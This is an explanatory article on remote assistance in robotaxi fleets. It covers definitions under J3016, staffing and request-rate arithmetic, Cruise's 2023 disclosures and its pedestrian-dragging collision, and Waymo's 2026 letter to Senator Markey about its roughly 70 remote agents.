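# Remote Assistance in Robotaxi Fleets: Staffing, Request Rates and Public Reporting

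## How a driverless taxi asks for human help

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by sensors and software, with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, such as an odd row of traffic cones, it can send a request over a wireless link to a person in a remote center. That person looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sends back advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars were providing over 400,000 rides and covering four million miles a week in February 2026. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, and its competitors Zoox, Tesla and Motional all employ people to answer these requests. Zoox calls them "tacticians" and Tesla calls them "remote assistance operators"; a neutral term is "remote agent".

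How much a driverless taxi drives itself depends on what its remote agents do and how often they do it. Both are easy to misunderstand without a few definitions.

### What counts as driving

A car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the dynamic driving task. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parts of that task: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and recognizing what is on it, responding, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others with lights or horn. Scheduling a trip and choosing its destination or waypoints are not part of the task, so a dispatcher who sends a car to the airport is not performing it.

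California borrows much of this vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is normally a Level 4 vehicle. Within a limited area and set of conditions, the ADS does the whole dynamic driving task and must bring the vehicle to safety by itself if something fails.

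J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person outside the car gives in response to some event, and the ADS may use or reject it while continuing to drive. In remote driving, a person outside the car performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time.

In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, describes a car whose lane is blocked by a double-parked vehicle. The car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, so it signals the operations center. If a person there steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling classes the car as Level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the pass itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4. If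 a cyclist appeared halfway through the pass, the remote driver would have to brake in the first case, and the automated driving system (ADS) would in the second.

People in the industry kept confusing remote assistance with remote driving, and in November 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, published a best practice on the subject. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the consortium also separates remote assistance from remote monitoring, dispatching and customer support, even where one worker does several of these jobs. Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, helped to write the definitions and applies them strictly. According to Interiano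 (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, its trucks have no facility for remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor an intruder could drive one remotely.

Continuous monitoring means that a person watches a car, or a group of cars, for signs of trouble whether or not the ADS has sent a request. Waymo's agents respond to requests and do not keep watch over particular vehicles. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts monitoring as remote driving when the person watches the road ready to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Under that definition, a worker who watches a video feed with a hand over a stop button is a driver, even if they never steer.

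Rider support is easier to classify because it consists of talking to passengers who have a question or want to change the trip, and it doesn't involve the driving. But according to Tesla's reply to Senator Markey, the same operators speak with riders over two-way audio and respond to the automated driving system (ADS), which makes it harder to count the staff who support the driving.

Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, doubts that assisting and driving are as distinct as the standards make them. In letters to the companies, Markey (2026) accepted that remote agents do not directly control the steering or brakes, but argued that specific directives to an ADS can be hard to tell apart from operating the car. The objection is strongest when an agent proposes a path for the car to follow, which Waymo, Motional and Zoox all allow. The three companies respond that the ADS checks the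 path before and while driving it, but how well this answers the objection depends on what an ADS can check.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The automated driving system detects the cones but can't determine with confidence which lane they close.

Cars from different companies behave differently when they request help. A Motional car usually comes to a controlled stop or is already moving very slowly when it asks, according to Motional's reply to Markey. A Waymo car may send a request as a form of redundancy even when its ADS could confidently proceed without an answer, so a request doesn't prove that the car is stuck. Some Waymo requests have little to do with driving, such as those that only require an agent to check whether the cabin is empty or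 clean.

The request is a question, in this example "Which lane do the cones close?" The agent who opens it can view live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS perceives around the car, and can rewind the feeds to see what led to the scene. Motional's cars attach a proposed plan to the question, and the agent can approve it or suggest another.

Software first matches the request to an agent. Waymo keeps its agents in a common pool and matches each request to one who is free and certified for that type of request. Collisions and other emergencies go to a senior team. Tesla's agents watch a queue of help requests, but they cannot connect to a car at will; the company's software assigns them.

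Waymo says a remote agent can answer the car's request by indicating that a lane is closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, proposing a path. Motional gives the example of a congested pickup area, where an agent might suggest two lane changes in a row to get around it instead of waiting for the blockage to clear.

The ADS then compares the advice with its current sensor data. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a recorded case in which an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then merged back onto the road after the agent proposed it. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, also lets its ADS reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Zoox says that if the scene has changed since the agent saw it, the car should not act on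 advice that conflicts with what is now in front of it.

The ADS is a strong check on an agent who sends the car toward an object, but probably a much weaker one on an agent who misreads the scene. It can verify that a lane is free of cyclists, but it cannot verify in the same way that the cones close the left lane and not the right one, because that is what it needed help to determine. Aurora's *Teleassist* describes a similar case, in which a vehicle waits at a junction until a specialist notices a traffic guard waving everyone down another street, a fact that scanning for obstacles would not have revealed.

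Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for assistance might be a worry for a company's costs but not for safety, because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. He sees the danger in a car that is confused, does not realize it and therefore never calls. His argument seems right when a human's answer arrives late or not at all, but it is less convincing when the answer is wrong, for the reason just given.

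After the car moves on, the agent returns to the pool. Waymo reports that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. The ADS often resolves the situation before an agent replies, because a truck pulls away or the car gets a better view. Waymo says this happens with the "vast majority" of its requests. There are therefore many more requests than answers. Neither requests nor answers count as disengagements, the switches out of autonomous mode recorded in California's former test reports, because the ADS stays engaged throughout.

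### When no answer comes

The link to a remote agent can fail, and agents can all be busy at once. AVSC says that when circumstances exceed what an ADS can handle, the ADS should bring the vehicle into a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Ideally, the car is parked at the roadside.

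Companies plan for a missing reply or lost connection in slightly different ways. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when a reply doesn't arrive, whatever the cause. The truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. If a Motional car loses its connection during a session, it stops in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Waymo's cars can keep driving after they lose contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. If remote advice can't solve the problem, the company sends people, and at Waymo a roadside crew may have to retrieve the car manually.

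A vehicle is Level 4 because it is guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Wendling explained that a Level 3 car may well manage to pull onto a shoulder on its own, but if it fails on a bridge without one, it is not guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition, so a person has to be ready to take over.

A driverless taxi that stops to minimize risk still poses some, mostly to other people. If it stops in a traffic lane, it will not run into anybody, but it may hold up a bus or a fire engine. Slow answers from remote assistants therefore do more harm by leaving streets blocked than by causing collisions.

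### Latency and response time

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote center. Total response time is the time from when the ADS sends its request to when it receives an answer. It includes latency in both directions, the wait for a free agent, and the time the agent needs to look and decide. Public arguments about remote centers often confuse the two.

Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds to its center in Michigan. A car going 30 miles an hour travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, and 22 feet before a response from the center could reach it. This is a serious problem for remote driving because it delays every steering correction. Markey cites research in which a latency of 300 milliseconds worsened driving performance.

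The finding carries over poorly to remote assistance, where the ADS does the braking and a fraction of a second of signal delay is small compared with the time a person needs to understand an image. The total response time matters more there, and the companies are vaguer about it. Waymo describes its average only as "a matter of seconds", without giving a number. Markey had also asked for the worst case, but a median doesn't show how long the slower half of signals take, or how long a car waits when every agent is busy.

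### Four ways to measure the help

Four measures of remote assistance circulate in public, and people often quote one as if it were another.

The request rate is the number of requests per mile, per trip or per vehicle-hour. Converting a per-mile rate to an hourly one requires the average speed. For example, a car that averages 15 miles an hour and sends a request every 7.5 miles sends two an hour. The assisted-time share is the percentage of driving time during which a session is open. The on-duty ratio is the number of vehicles divided by the number of remote agents working at a given moment. The headcount ratio instead divides employees by vehicles, and it counts employees on every shift and in whichever jobs the source chose to include.

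A short formula connects them:

average busy agents = active vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × mean handling time in hours

Handling time is how long one request occupies an agent. Active vehicles are those on the road, excluding those charging or parked at a depot. The formula is a case of Little's law, a basic result about queues, and it holds for long-run averages whether requests arrive evenly or in clusters. The rate and the handling time must cover the same requests. If the rate includes requests that the ADS resolved on its own, the mean handling time must include them too, counting the few seconds, or zero, that each took of an agent's time.

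Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, each sends two requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet sends 2,000 requests an hour, which keeps about 17 agents busy on average (1,000 × 2 × 30/3,600 = 16.7). Each car has a session open for one minute of the hour, so the assisted-time share is 1.7 percent.

This fleet needs more than 17 agents on duty, because requests bunch up by chance and 17 agents would be busy nearly all the time, so a queue would soon form. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, the number of sessions open at once varies around 17 with a standard deviation of about four, so 25 agents would be enough at nearly all times. In a citywide power cut, the cars' problems are no longer independent, and the average is of little use for planning. With 25 agents on duty, the on-duty ratio is 40 cars to one agent. Staffing one desk around the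 clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks before holidays and training, so 25 desks need at least 105 employees.

| Measure | Value for the imaginary fleet |
|---|---|
| Request rate | 2 per vehicle-hour |
| Assisted-time share | 1.7 percent |
| On-duty ratio | 40 vehicles per agent |
| Headcount ratio | about 0.1 employees per vehicle |

All four figures describe the same operation on the same day. A critic could report that the cars, if they run around the clock, request help 48,000 times a day, and the company could reply that they drive without assistance more than 98 percent of the time. The headcount ratio is the most loosely defined of the four. Counting rider support and roadside crews may double or triple it, even though the cars send no more requests.

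Calculating the request rate from staffing also requires knowing the handling time. For 1,000 cars, an average of 17 busy agents is consistent with two requests per car per hour at 30 seconds each, or twelve at five seconds each. The number of agents on duty narrows down the rate even less because it includes those waiting for work.

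## Cruise in 2023: 1.5 workers per car and a request every few miles

In November 2023, all four kinds of figure came out within four days for the fleet run by Cruise, a San Francisco company. General Motors had bought Cruise in 2016, and the company had been running a driverless ride service since September 2021. A newspaper published a request rate and a headcount ratio, and Cruise responded with an assisted-time share and an on-duty ratio. At first glance, the two sets of figures seem inconsistent.

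These figures came out after a collision. According to the investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco on October 2, 2023, and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise then grounded its driverless cars in every city.

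The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (November 3, 2023) reported 1.5 operations workers per vehicle at Cruise, which had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco. Two people familiar with the operations told the paper that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The article said they often had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signaled a problem. That wording could describe either steering a car or advising one, but it was easy to read as steering.

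### Cruise's reply

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied two days later on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. CNBC asked the company for more detail the next day. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* summarizes what CNBC learned, and a reader's comment there reproduces Vogt's post.

Vogt did not dispute the mileage figure. He said it counted how often a car opened a remote assistance session. Cars resolved many of these sessions before a person looked at them, he said, because Cruise often had its cars request help before it was clear they needed it. Many other sessions were quick requests to confirm that it was all right to proceed. Some took longer and involved guiding the car through a tricky situation. In total, sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of driverless time in complex urban areas.

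A Cruise spokesperson narrowed the mileage figure to one session every four to five miles in the driverless fleet. She said agents answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, and that one agent had served roughly 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes her examples of what triggered a session, such as construction blocking the car's path or an object the car could not identify. She described what the agents provided as "wayfinding intel", which makes it remote assistance rather than remote driving.

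Vogt believed that the Times's figure of 1.5 workers per car included people who clean, charge and maintain the vehicles. He also said that Cruise employed more agents than its small fleet normally needed so that it could handle local bursts of requests, and that a larger fleet would need fewer agents per car.

| Measure | The New York Times | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | one every 2.5 to 5 miles | one every 4 to 5 miles |
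| Assisted-time share | not given | 2 to 4 percent |
| On-duty ratio | not given | 15 to 20 cars per agent |
| Headcount ratio | 1.5 workers per car | not given |

With 200 cars on the road, receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time on average, four to eight sessions are open at once on average. Gizmodo wrote that the remote center was helping out "pretty much all the time", which was true of the center as a whole but not of any one car.

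### Whether the figures fit together

Checking the request rate against the assisted-time share requires the average speed of Cruise's cars, which the company did not supply. Suppose it was 12 miles an hour, including stops at traffic lights. A car would then take 20 minutes to cover four miles and 25 minutes to cover five. One session would last 24 seconds if it took up 2 percent of the 20 minutes, or 60 seconds if it took up 4 percent of the 25 minutes. An average in that range is believable for a mixture of very short confirmations and a few long detours.

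The exact speed matters little. Sessions would last 36 to 90 seconds at 8 miles an hour and 19 to 48 seconds at 15 miles an hour. At 12 miles an hour, even the Times's lowest figure, a session every 2.5 miles, fits Vogt's percentages if sessions lasted 15 to 30 seconds.

Calculating how busy the agents were doesn't require the cars' speed. An agent who serves 15 cars, each in a session 2 percent of the time, is busy 30 percent of the time. With 20 cars at 4 percent, the agent is busy 80 percent of the time. This assumes that each open session occupies one agent from start to finish, which overstates the work because cars close some sessions before an agent looks at them.

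Cruise's answering speed suggests that its agents were busy less than 80 percent of the time. Call centers use a queueing formula, Erlang C, to estimate how many callers will have to wait. By that formula, if 20 agents served 400 cars and requests arrived at random, about one session in four would have to wait if the agents were busy 80 percent of the time, and about one in 40 if they were busy 60 percent of the time. Cruise could hardly have answered 98 percent of sessions within three seconds unless its agents were free for about 40 percent of their shift. That agrees with Vogt's remark about deliberate overstaffing.

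Comparing this with the Times's 1.5 workers per car requires converting desks to employees. Fortune (2024) describes a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where hourly agents monitored the fleet 24 hours a day. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time workers. If each desk covers 15 to 20 cars, that is 0.21 to 0.28 workers per car, less than a fifth of the Times's figure. If the Times and Cruise were both right, at least 1.2 workers per car did work other than remote assistance. In a fleet of 400 cars with 600 workers, about 84 to 112 of the workers would have been remote agents.

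This calculation assumes that agents take no time off and that as many cars are on the road at 4 a.m. as at 6 p.m. Time off would raise the number of agents needed, and a smaller night fleet would lower it. Even with six workers per desk, remote assistance would account for only 0.3 to 0.4 workers per car.

Vogt had argued that 2 to 4 percent was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money, especially since human review was useful in some situations. The arithmetic supports this. At 1.5 full-time workers per car, staff worked 60 hours a week for each car, including 8.4 to 11.2 hours by remote agents. If Cruise had halved its sessions and cut the agents in proportion, it would have saved about four to six hours per car per week, less than a tenth of the total. The other jobs offered much larger potential savings. But his argument is about cost, not how well the cars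 would have coped if nobody had answered their requests.

### The critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been skeptical of driverless cars since 2016, responded before Vogt did. His article *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* compared the company to the blood-testing firm that had sold a technology it did not have. He took the Times's figure to mean 1.5 "external operators" for every vehicle, which is five to seven times too many if Cruise's on-duty ratio was correct. He acknowledged that nobody outside the company knew what the numbers referred to, and that Cruise might only have been fussy about minor things. After Vogt replied, Marcus wrote that Vogt had essentially confirmed a need for very regular human intervention, though Vogt had confirmed only that the cars called regularly.

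Marcus also thought that a commercial product could not be profitable if it needed remote operators so often. Brad Templeton, a writer and consultant who had worked on Google's early self-driving cars, disagreed. In *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* (2023), he argued that calling for help a few times an hour was not a safety issue and did not hurt commercial viability.

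Templeton seems to have been right about the cost. One agent for 15 to 20 cars is 5 to 7 percent of the labor of putting a driver in each. Even the full 1.5 workers per car is fewer than a taxi needs when people drive it around the clock, which takes 4.2 full-time drivers in addition to cleaning and repairs. Cruise had other reasons to lose money. According to the Times, each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, and General Motors had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on the company.

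Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, had taken almost 40 rides in Cruise cars. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III*, Brooks (2023) concluded that the cars were "not even autonomous" because human operators had been intervening in almost 5 percent of rides. He seems to have misremembered Vogt's figure, which was a percentage of time. The percentage of rides with a session must have been far higher. If sessions came at random, every four to five miles on average, about half of all three-mile rides would have included at least one, although a person would not have done anything in some of those sessions.

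The mistake does not undermine Brooks's objection, because he does not consider a car driverless if a person in a remote center can intervene. Under J3016, the SAE standard, a car can be Level 4 no matter how many requests for advice it sends. More data from Cruise would not have settled which definition to use, because neither is a finding about its cars.

Brooks predicted that 50 major American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He has since relaxed his criterion to count services with remote human help toward that total, though he calls them "watered down". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the human intervention rate to be the key metric for whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States.

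### The number Vogt left out

Vogt did not give that rate for Cruise. He said that the cars resolved "many" sessions by themselves, but neither he nor the spokesperson said how many. The cars had a session every four to five miles, so they needed a human answer at most that often, and the true rate could be much lower.

The share of sessions that people answered cannot be calculated from the other figures. Suppose the average session lasted 40 seconds and those that the car resolved alone lasted five. People might have answered a fifth of the sessions and spent three minutes on each, or four-fifths and spent about 49 seconds on each. The request rate, the assisted-time share and the number of agents would be the same in both cases, but a car would have needed a person every 20 to 25 miles in the first and every five or six in the second.

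Two of Cruise's statements are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If agents answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, a car that resolved its problem before anyone looked must usually have done so almost immediately. Perhaps "answered" meant only that the session had reached an agent's screen, and the agent still had to look at the scene and understand it. In that case, the three seconds exclude much of the total response time.

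Because there was no figure for answers, people kept using the figure for sessions in its place. The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), which represents transit workers and opposes much of the spending on automated vehicles, wrote that remote monitors had assisted Cruise's cars every three to five miles. Cruise still disclosed more than its competitors later did. In 2026, Senator Markey's office reported that all seven companies it asked had refused to reveal how often their cars need help. Marcus's 2023 call for California to demand such answers from the whole industry now looks better justified than the comparison to Theranos in the same essay.

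### What the remote agents did on October 2

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the collision and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators. Both reports are in Cruise's filing.

Exponent found that the car hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, and that braking might not have prevented the impact even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, moved forward again at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and reached its final position 8.8 seconds after the impact. The ADS had wrongly determined that the woman was at the car's side, so it looked for a place to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal collision. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there,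 but a map error kept the ADS from recognizing this. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the ADS treated as a malfunction.

A remote agent could have done very little in that time. The control room received a three-second video. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the investigation, says it covers the three seconds just after the impact. The car was moving again before those three seconds ended. Fortune reports that the car had mislabeled the collision and begun to pull over by the time the video reached the agents.

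One passage in Quinn Emanuel's report gives the agents a larger role. It says a Cruise employee's proposed explanation to federal regulators was that Remote Assistance had characterized the accident as a "minor collision", for which the planned response was to pull over. But the meeting notes, as Luu quotes them, record only that the impact was "detected as a minor collision", with no mention of who or what detected it. Exponent blames the ADS for that classification. Its account is much more plausible, since the car started moving again within two seconds.

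What the agents saw is less clear. When a Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team on October 10 and 12, one recalled seeing the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said you could "see and hear the bumps". Another recalled seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two agents only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other did not respond, so the lawyers could not verify either account.

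Cruise could have learned more from its agents, and sooner. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone had spoken to them before those interviews, more than a week after the collision, although remote staff are the first to see an accident. At 3:45 on the morning after the collision, an engineering director concluded from the remote center's data that the car had probably dragged the woman. Later that day, a Cruise manager told an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) by telephone that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, according to the analyst's declaration. That description omits that the car dragged the woman 20 feet between stopping and contacting remote assistance.

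Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment. Its review was internal, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions. These limits are a good reason for caution about the report's findings on who knew what. They matter less for its account of the car's movements, which Exponent reconstructed from video and sensor data, although Cruise supplied those too.

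The collision resembles the danger Koopman described, in which a car is confused and does not realize it. The ADS did not request help in deciding whether it was safe to pull over, because it registered no uncertainty about where the woman was. A request rate counts only the cases in which an ADS registers uncertainty, so it would not have given warning of this error.

### How General Motors closed the business

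Vogt resigned about two weeks after his post on Hacker News (Fortune, 2023). By then Cruise had recalled 950 vehicles because of the collision, and in December 2023 it laid off a large part of its staff. It returned to some cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel, but it never reopened its driverless taxi service.

In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention remote assistance as a reason. It moved the technical work into driver assistance for privately owned cars.

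## Waymo in 2026: about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars

While General Motors was winding down Cruise, Waymo was adding cars and cities. In May 2024, according to Waymo, its cars drove tens of thousands of miles a day with nobody at the wheel. By February 2026 they were driving more than half a million. In a February 17 letter answering Senator Markey's questions about remote assistance, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, said about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty.

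Cruise reported 15 to 20 cars per agent in 2023. Waymo's ratio appears more than twice as high, but the two companies may have counted cars differently, and neither ratio measures how often a car needs an agent's help.

### Who answers which request

The agents work from a shared pool, so none of them is assigned a fixed set of 43 cars. McNamara, a former Navy pilot, cited this in rejecting Markey's comparison of the agents to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

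The requests range from quick cabin checks to proposing a path. Waymo's 2024 explainer describes a car on a narrow, blocked street that has to make way for a truck. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but an agent's guidance apparently let this one use a driveway for extra room. The car's sensors could presumably detect the driveway. The agent added the judgment that an exception was acceptable, which is a larger contribution than explaining which lane some cones close.

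Agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live. An agent's account opens only the tools the agent has qualified to use, and agents have no access to the systems that enforce this restriction.

Certification also makes Waymo's agents only partly interchangeable, so the company gets only some of the efficiency of a large pool. In a large pool, an agent is more likely to be free when a request arrives. By the Erlang C formula, if 70 interchangeable agents were busy 80 percent of the time, about one request in 20 would have to wait, compared with one in four for 20 agents who were equally busy.

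The most senior agents belong to the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing, and collect the data that regulators require. The 70 agents on duty include this team. A collision probably occupies an agent for much longer than a question about cones, so fewer than 70 people are available for ordinary requests. Waymo has not published the team's size.

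Waymo says a request to confirm a collision should reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car is designed to pull over after detecting a collision whether or not anyone confirms it. Cruise's car also pulled over after a collision, and dragged a woman as it did so. McNamara's letter does not explain how a Waymo car would determine that it should stay where it is.

### Four centers on two continents

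The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. If one center has an outage, software reassigns its work to the others. About half the agents are in the United States, including the whole Event Response Team, so most of the agents who answer ordinary requests are probably in the Philippines. For example, if 14 of the 70 agents were on that team, 35 of the remaining 56 would be in the Philippines.

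Waymo and outside vendors jointly supervise the Philippine centers. Agents there need a Philippine driver's license, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and they study the road rules where the cars drive. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Markey and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had objected to the use of overseas staff.

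### The 2 mph prompt

Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour. The car travels a short distance at fixed steering angles until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

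McNamara described the tool when asked whether Waymo's agents ever drive a car remotely, and he said they do not. Under J3016, the SAE standard, whether an agent using the tool is driving depends on what the ADS does during the maneuver. If the ADS keeps watching the road and can refuse to move, the prompt resembles unusually specific advice. If the agent has to watch for approaching traffic and stop the car in time, the agent is performing part of the dynamic driving task, however slowly the car moves. The letter says in general terms that the ADS stays in control, but it does not explain how the ADS and the agent divide these tasks during the 2 mph prompt.

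The tool's main setting was freeways, which Waymo stopped using nationwide in November after a ban in California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Before that, Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

### Training and performance

Applicants need at least five years of clean driving history. They also take drug, color-blindness and spatial recognition tests, and Waymo checks their criminal records. Every three months, 45 percent of agents take a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about nine in ten agents take at least one random test a year.

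Trainees first attend lectures on how the ADS works and watch experienced agents. They then practice in simulations that replay recorded events, and work under supervision with the live tools. An instructor evaluates them at each level. All agents must recertify every six months, and an agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before handling live requests again.

Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Team leads review a sample of each agent's work and hold monthly coaching sessions. The two measures can conflict, because an agent who takes another ten seconds to study a confusing scene may be more likely to get it right. Waymo has not published results for either measure. The error rate would be especially useful, since an ADS has difficulty detecting that an agent has misread a scene.

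### What TÜV SÜD checked

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance program. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument and evidence that its cars are safe enough to drive on public roads. The two audits took several months.

For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed Waymo's training and how the company applied its policies. They spent several days at one of its facilities watching agents train and work. According to McNamara, the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether the agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice on remote assistance. McNamara believes Waymo was the first company to undergo such an audit.

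The finding is some evidence about whether agents drive the cars, because outsiders watched the work and compared it with a written definition. It is weaker evidence about how well the arrangement performs, because an auditor can confirm that a company trains its agents and reviews their mistakes without measuring how many they make. Waymo's announcement includes no error rate, request rate or response time. It also came a month before a power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of requests, a problem that auditors visiting on ordinary working days would be unlikely to see.

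### How many cars per agent

The ratio of 43 cars to one agent is based on the whole fleet, but some cars are always charging, parked or under repair. Waymo reported four million miles a week for 3,000 cars, or about 190 miles per car per day. At an average of 15 miles an hour, each car would drive for just under 13 hours a day. On average, about 1,590 cars would be driving at any moment, or 23 for each agent.

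Waymo does not publish its cars' average speed. An average of 12 miles an hour would mean 28 moving cars per agent, and 20 miles an hour would mean 17. If Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 cars per agent included only cars on the road, the two companies had fairly similar ratios. Waymo's ratio would be higher if it included cars waiting at the curb for a passenger, which are also in service.

The number of agents on duty also varies, so 70 is probably a rounded average. The example shifts in McNamara's letter last nine hours and overlap by an hour, and demand changes during the day.

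At 4.2 full-time workers per desk, 70 desks need at least 294 people, or about 0.1 per car. The New York Times reported 1.5 workers per car for Cruise, but that number covered many more jobs. Waymo's 70 agents do not include the mechanics, cleaners and charging staff at its depots, or the roadside crews who retrieve stuck cars. In a January filing with the CPUC, Waymo (2026) also described a separate Rider Support team that calls passengers when a trip is interrupted, and a round-the-clock team of incident managers. McNamara called the remote agents a relatively small portion of the staff supporting the fleet.

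### From staffing to a request rate

Seventy agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week supply 11,760 agent-hours. Waymo's four million weekly miles work out to about 340 miles per agent-hour, and its 400,000 weekly rides to about 106 seconds of on-duty agent time per ride.

Those 106 seconds include time that agents spend waiting for a request. Calculating how often they answer one requires two more numbers, the share of their time that they are busy and the average time each answer takes:

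miles per answered request = 340 × mean handling time in hours ÷ share of time busy

If agents are busy half the time and each answer takes 30 seconds, each agent answers 60 requests an hour, and the fleet gets one answer for about every 6 miles it drives. If agents are busy a tenth of the time and each answer takes two minutes, each agent answers three requests an hour, and the fleet gets one answer for every 113 miles.

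| Share of time busy | Time per answer | Answers per agent-hour | Miles per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 30 seconds | 96 | 3.5 |
| 50 percent | 30 seconds | 60 | 5.7 |
| 50 percent | 2 minutes | 15 | 23 |
| 10 percent | 30 seconds | 12 | 28 |
| 10 percent | 2 minutes | 3 | 113 |

All five rows are consistent with 70 agents and four million miles. A low share is plausible because a company that wants fast answers even when many cars call at once will keep many agents idle. A high share is also possible, since a large pool of agents can be quite busy without making many cars wait.

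Waymo's interactions typically last only seconds, so each car may need little help at a time. But if agents are busy for a given share of their shift, shorter interactions mean more of them. If each interaction took ten seconds and agents were busy only a tenth of the time, they would still answer a request for about every 9 miles the fleet drove.

Seventy agents could not drive the whole fleet remotely, and their number puts an upper limit on assisted time. If every agent were always busy with a different car, they would be assisting 70 of the 1,200 to 2,000 cars on the road, or 3.5 to 6 percent of driving time. The true share must be lower, since some agents are always waiting or dealing with parked cars.

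A commentary on the website Human Progress went further, taking the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations "without requesting human input". The ratio is evidence of how much of the time the cars drive unaided, but not of how often they request help, because a car that requested five seconds of help every mile would still drive unaided nearly all the time.

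### Falling requests, and requests that the car resolves

McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and uses the figures to plan staffing, but he declined to disclose them. He said improvements to the ADS had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, and that Waymo expected the decline to continue.

A better ADS would need help less often, so the claim is plausible. But requests per mile can fall for other reasons. Some of Waymo's requests are only precautions, so the company could reduce the total by setting the cars to send fewer of these. A fleet that adds many miles on wide suburban streets will also probably send fewer requests per mile than one that stays downtown, even if its software doesn't change.

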